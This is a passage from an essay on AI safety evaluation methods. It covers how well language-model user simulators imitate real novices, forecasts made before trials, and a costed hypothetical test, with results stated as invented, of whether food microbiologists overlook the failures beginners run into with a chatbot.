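A high escape rate wouldn't prove that expert testers overlook how novices use AI systems. Most users are novices, so they will cause most of the failures found after release, whoever did the testing. A company could also have a low escape rate because it didn't look for failures after release.

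### Simulated novices

Experts can pretend to be beginners, but asking people to think like beginners hasn't improved their predictions. Researchers have recently done much more to measure how well language models imitate users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers of an airline or a shop, using the same tasks and the same AI agent. They scored how closely the models resembled the people on a scale from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

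The simulated customers were too easy to help. They gave all their details at once and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. GPT-5.1 also overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the scale.

The simulators were particularly weak at imitating writing style. The best of the 16 in the main results scored 61 on it, compared with 87 for people, so they are a poor way to find out what happens when beginners phrase things badly. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users, and four models trained to imitate users or to behave more like humans all scored below 68 overall.

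A simulation can also get the average success rate about right but be wrong about particular tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which their agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With real Americans, the agent succeeded 45% of the time. But it succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated rate had been 60%.

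Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. They had run each task only five times, and an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way.

Information about real users makes simulators better. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), giving simulators profiles of users' knowledge and writing style brought their judgments of AI assistants closer to people's. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document creation. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing. The simulators missed some things that real users do and added things that real users don't do. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths looked like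 a promising first step towards fixing this.

These studies concern shopping, writing and similar tasks, so simulators might do better or worse at imitating someone who knows no biology. The simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial poorly predicted which scenarios people found hard. For now, simulators seem most useful for repeating a mistake thousands of times once someone has seen real novices make it.

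### Forecasts before a trial

Forecasts measure evaluators' errors directly, and they add little work if someone is running a trial anyway. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts from outside experts and forecasters, but a company could ask the people who write its tests. It should ask them to predict the result for each task as well as the total, since a total can't show whether someone ranked the tasks in the wrong order. Each person makes only a few predictions in one trial, so the results can't reliably separate good judgement from luck.

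Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would conclude from various results. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would raise their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. Committing to an answer in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Righetti thinks companies should also consider in advance which results would make them use new safeguards, and start developing them early because they can take months to build.

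### A modest test for a blind spot

A company could combine several of these methods in one small test. Suppose its chatbot advises people on preserving food at home, where a mistake can cause food poisoning. Food microbiologists know the science, but many rarely meet beginners. The numbers in this plan are suggestions, and the results are invented.

| Group | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
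| Novices who just use the chatbot | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Microbiologists told to find faults | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Microbiologists told to find faults beginners would run into | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Novices told to find faults beginners would run into | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Forecasts by the same 40 microbiologists | – | 1 | 40 |
| Food-safety specialists who grade the results | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 104 | | 400 |

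The 40 novices who just use the chatbot would supply the list of failures needed to measure coverage. Each would get four of eight everyday tasks, such as keeping a large crop of tomatoes until winter, and write down exactly what they would do, without preserving or eating anything. With 20 people on each task, a failure that affects one person in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once.

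The four graders would mark each of the chatbot's replies before reading what the novice planned to do. If they passed a reply but the novice's plan was dangerous, they would look for what the novice had misread or failed to notice. This would help the company find grading errors.

The method in *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates how much the list leaves out by dividing the number of failures that appeared only once by the total number of times anyone ran into a failure. If the novices ran into failures 160 times, and 16 failures appeared only once, about 10% of future encounters would involve a failure missing from the list. In simulations, this estimate was slightly too high on average. It will be too low if the company's customers are more varied than the 40 novices.

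Meanwhile, the 60 testers would search the same version of the chatbot, and the company would count how many of the listed failures each one found. The company should recruit testers who use chatbots about equally often. If even the microbiologists told to think about beginners missed failures that the novices found, their instructions couldn't explain the difference, and the company would have evidence of a blind spot.

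The test could detect only a fairly large difference. If the number of failures each tester finds has a standard deviation of 4 within each group, 20 people per group give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.6 between the group averages. The company would probably notice if novices averaged 12 and microbiologists 8, but not if microbiologists averaged 11.

The microbiologists would also have to miss the same failures as each other. Suppose the list contains 50 failures, each found by exactly five of the 40 people told to think about beginners. If knowledge of microbiology made no difference, the chance that all five people who found a given failure were novices would be about 2.4%, so only about one of the 50 failures should be found by novices alone. Ten such failures would be hard to explain by luck.

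After testing, but before seeing any results, the microbiologists would predict how many of the 20 novices on each task had ended up with a safe plan. They would also write the first message they expect a beginner to send. They would do this after testing because asking earlier would prompt the group with general instructions to think about beginners. Comparing the predictions with the results would show whether the microbiologists overestimated or underestimated how often novices succeed, and whether they badly misranked the tasks by difficulty. Smaller ranking errors would be hard to detect because, with 20 novices per task, the company could be confident that one task was harder than another only if their success rates differed by about 30 percentage points.

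Paying specialists $100 an hour and everyone else $20 would cost about $29,000, plus the cost of staff to run the test. Finding 44 specialists should be feasible, since Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial for which OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students.

A company couldn't safely run this test on a chatbot's knowledge of weapons, because novices would have to try to learn how to make a weapon. It could substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, as Active Site did with its virus, but it would have to assume that novices make the same mistakes on both tasks.
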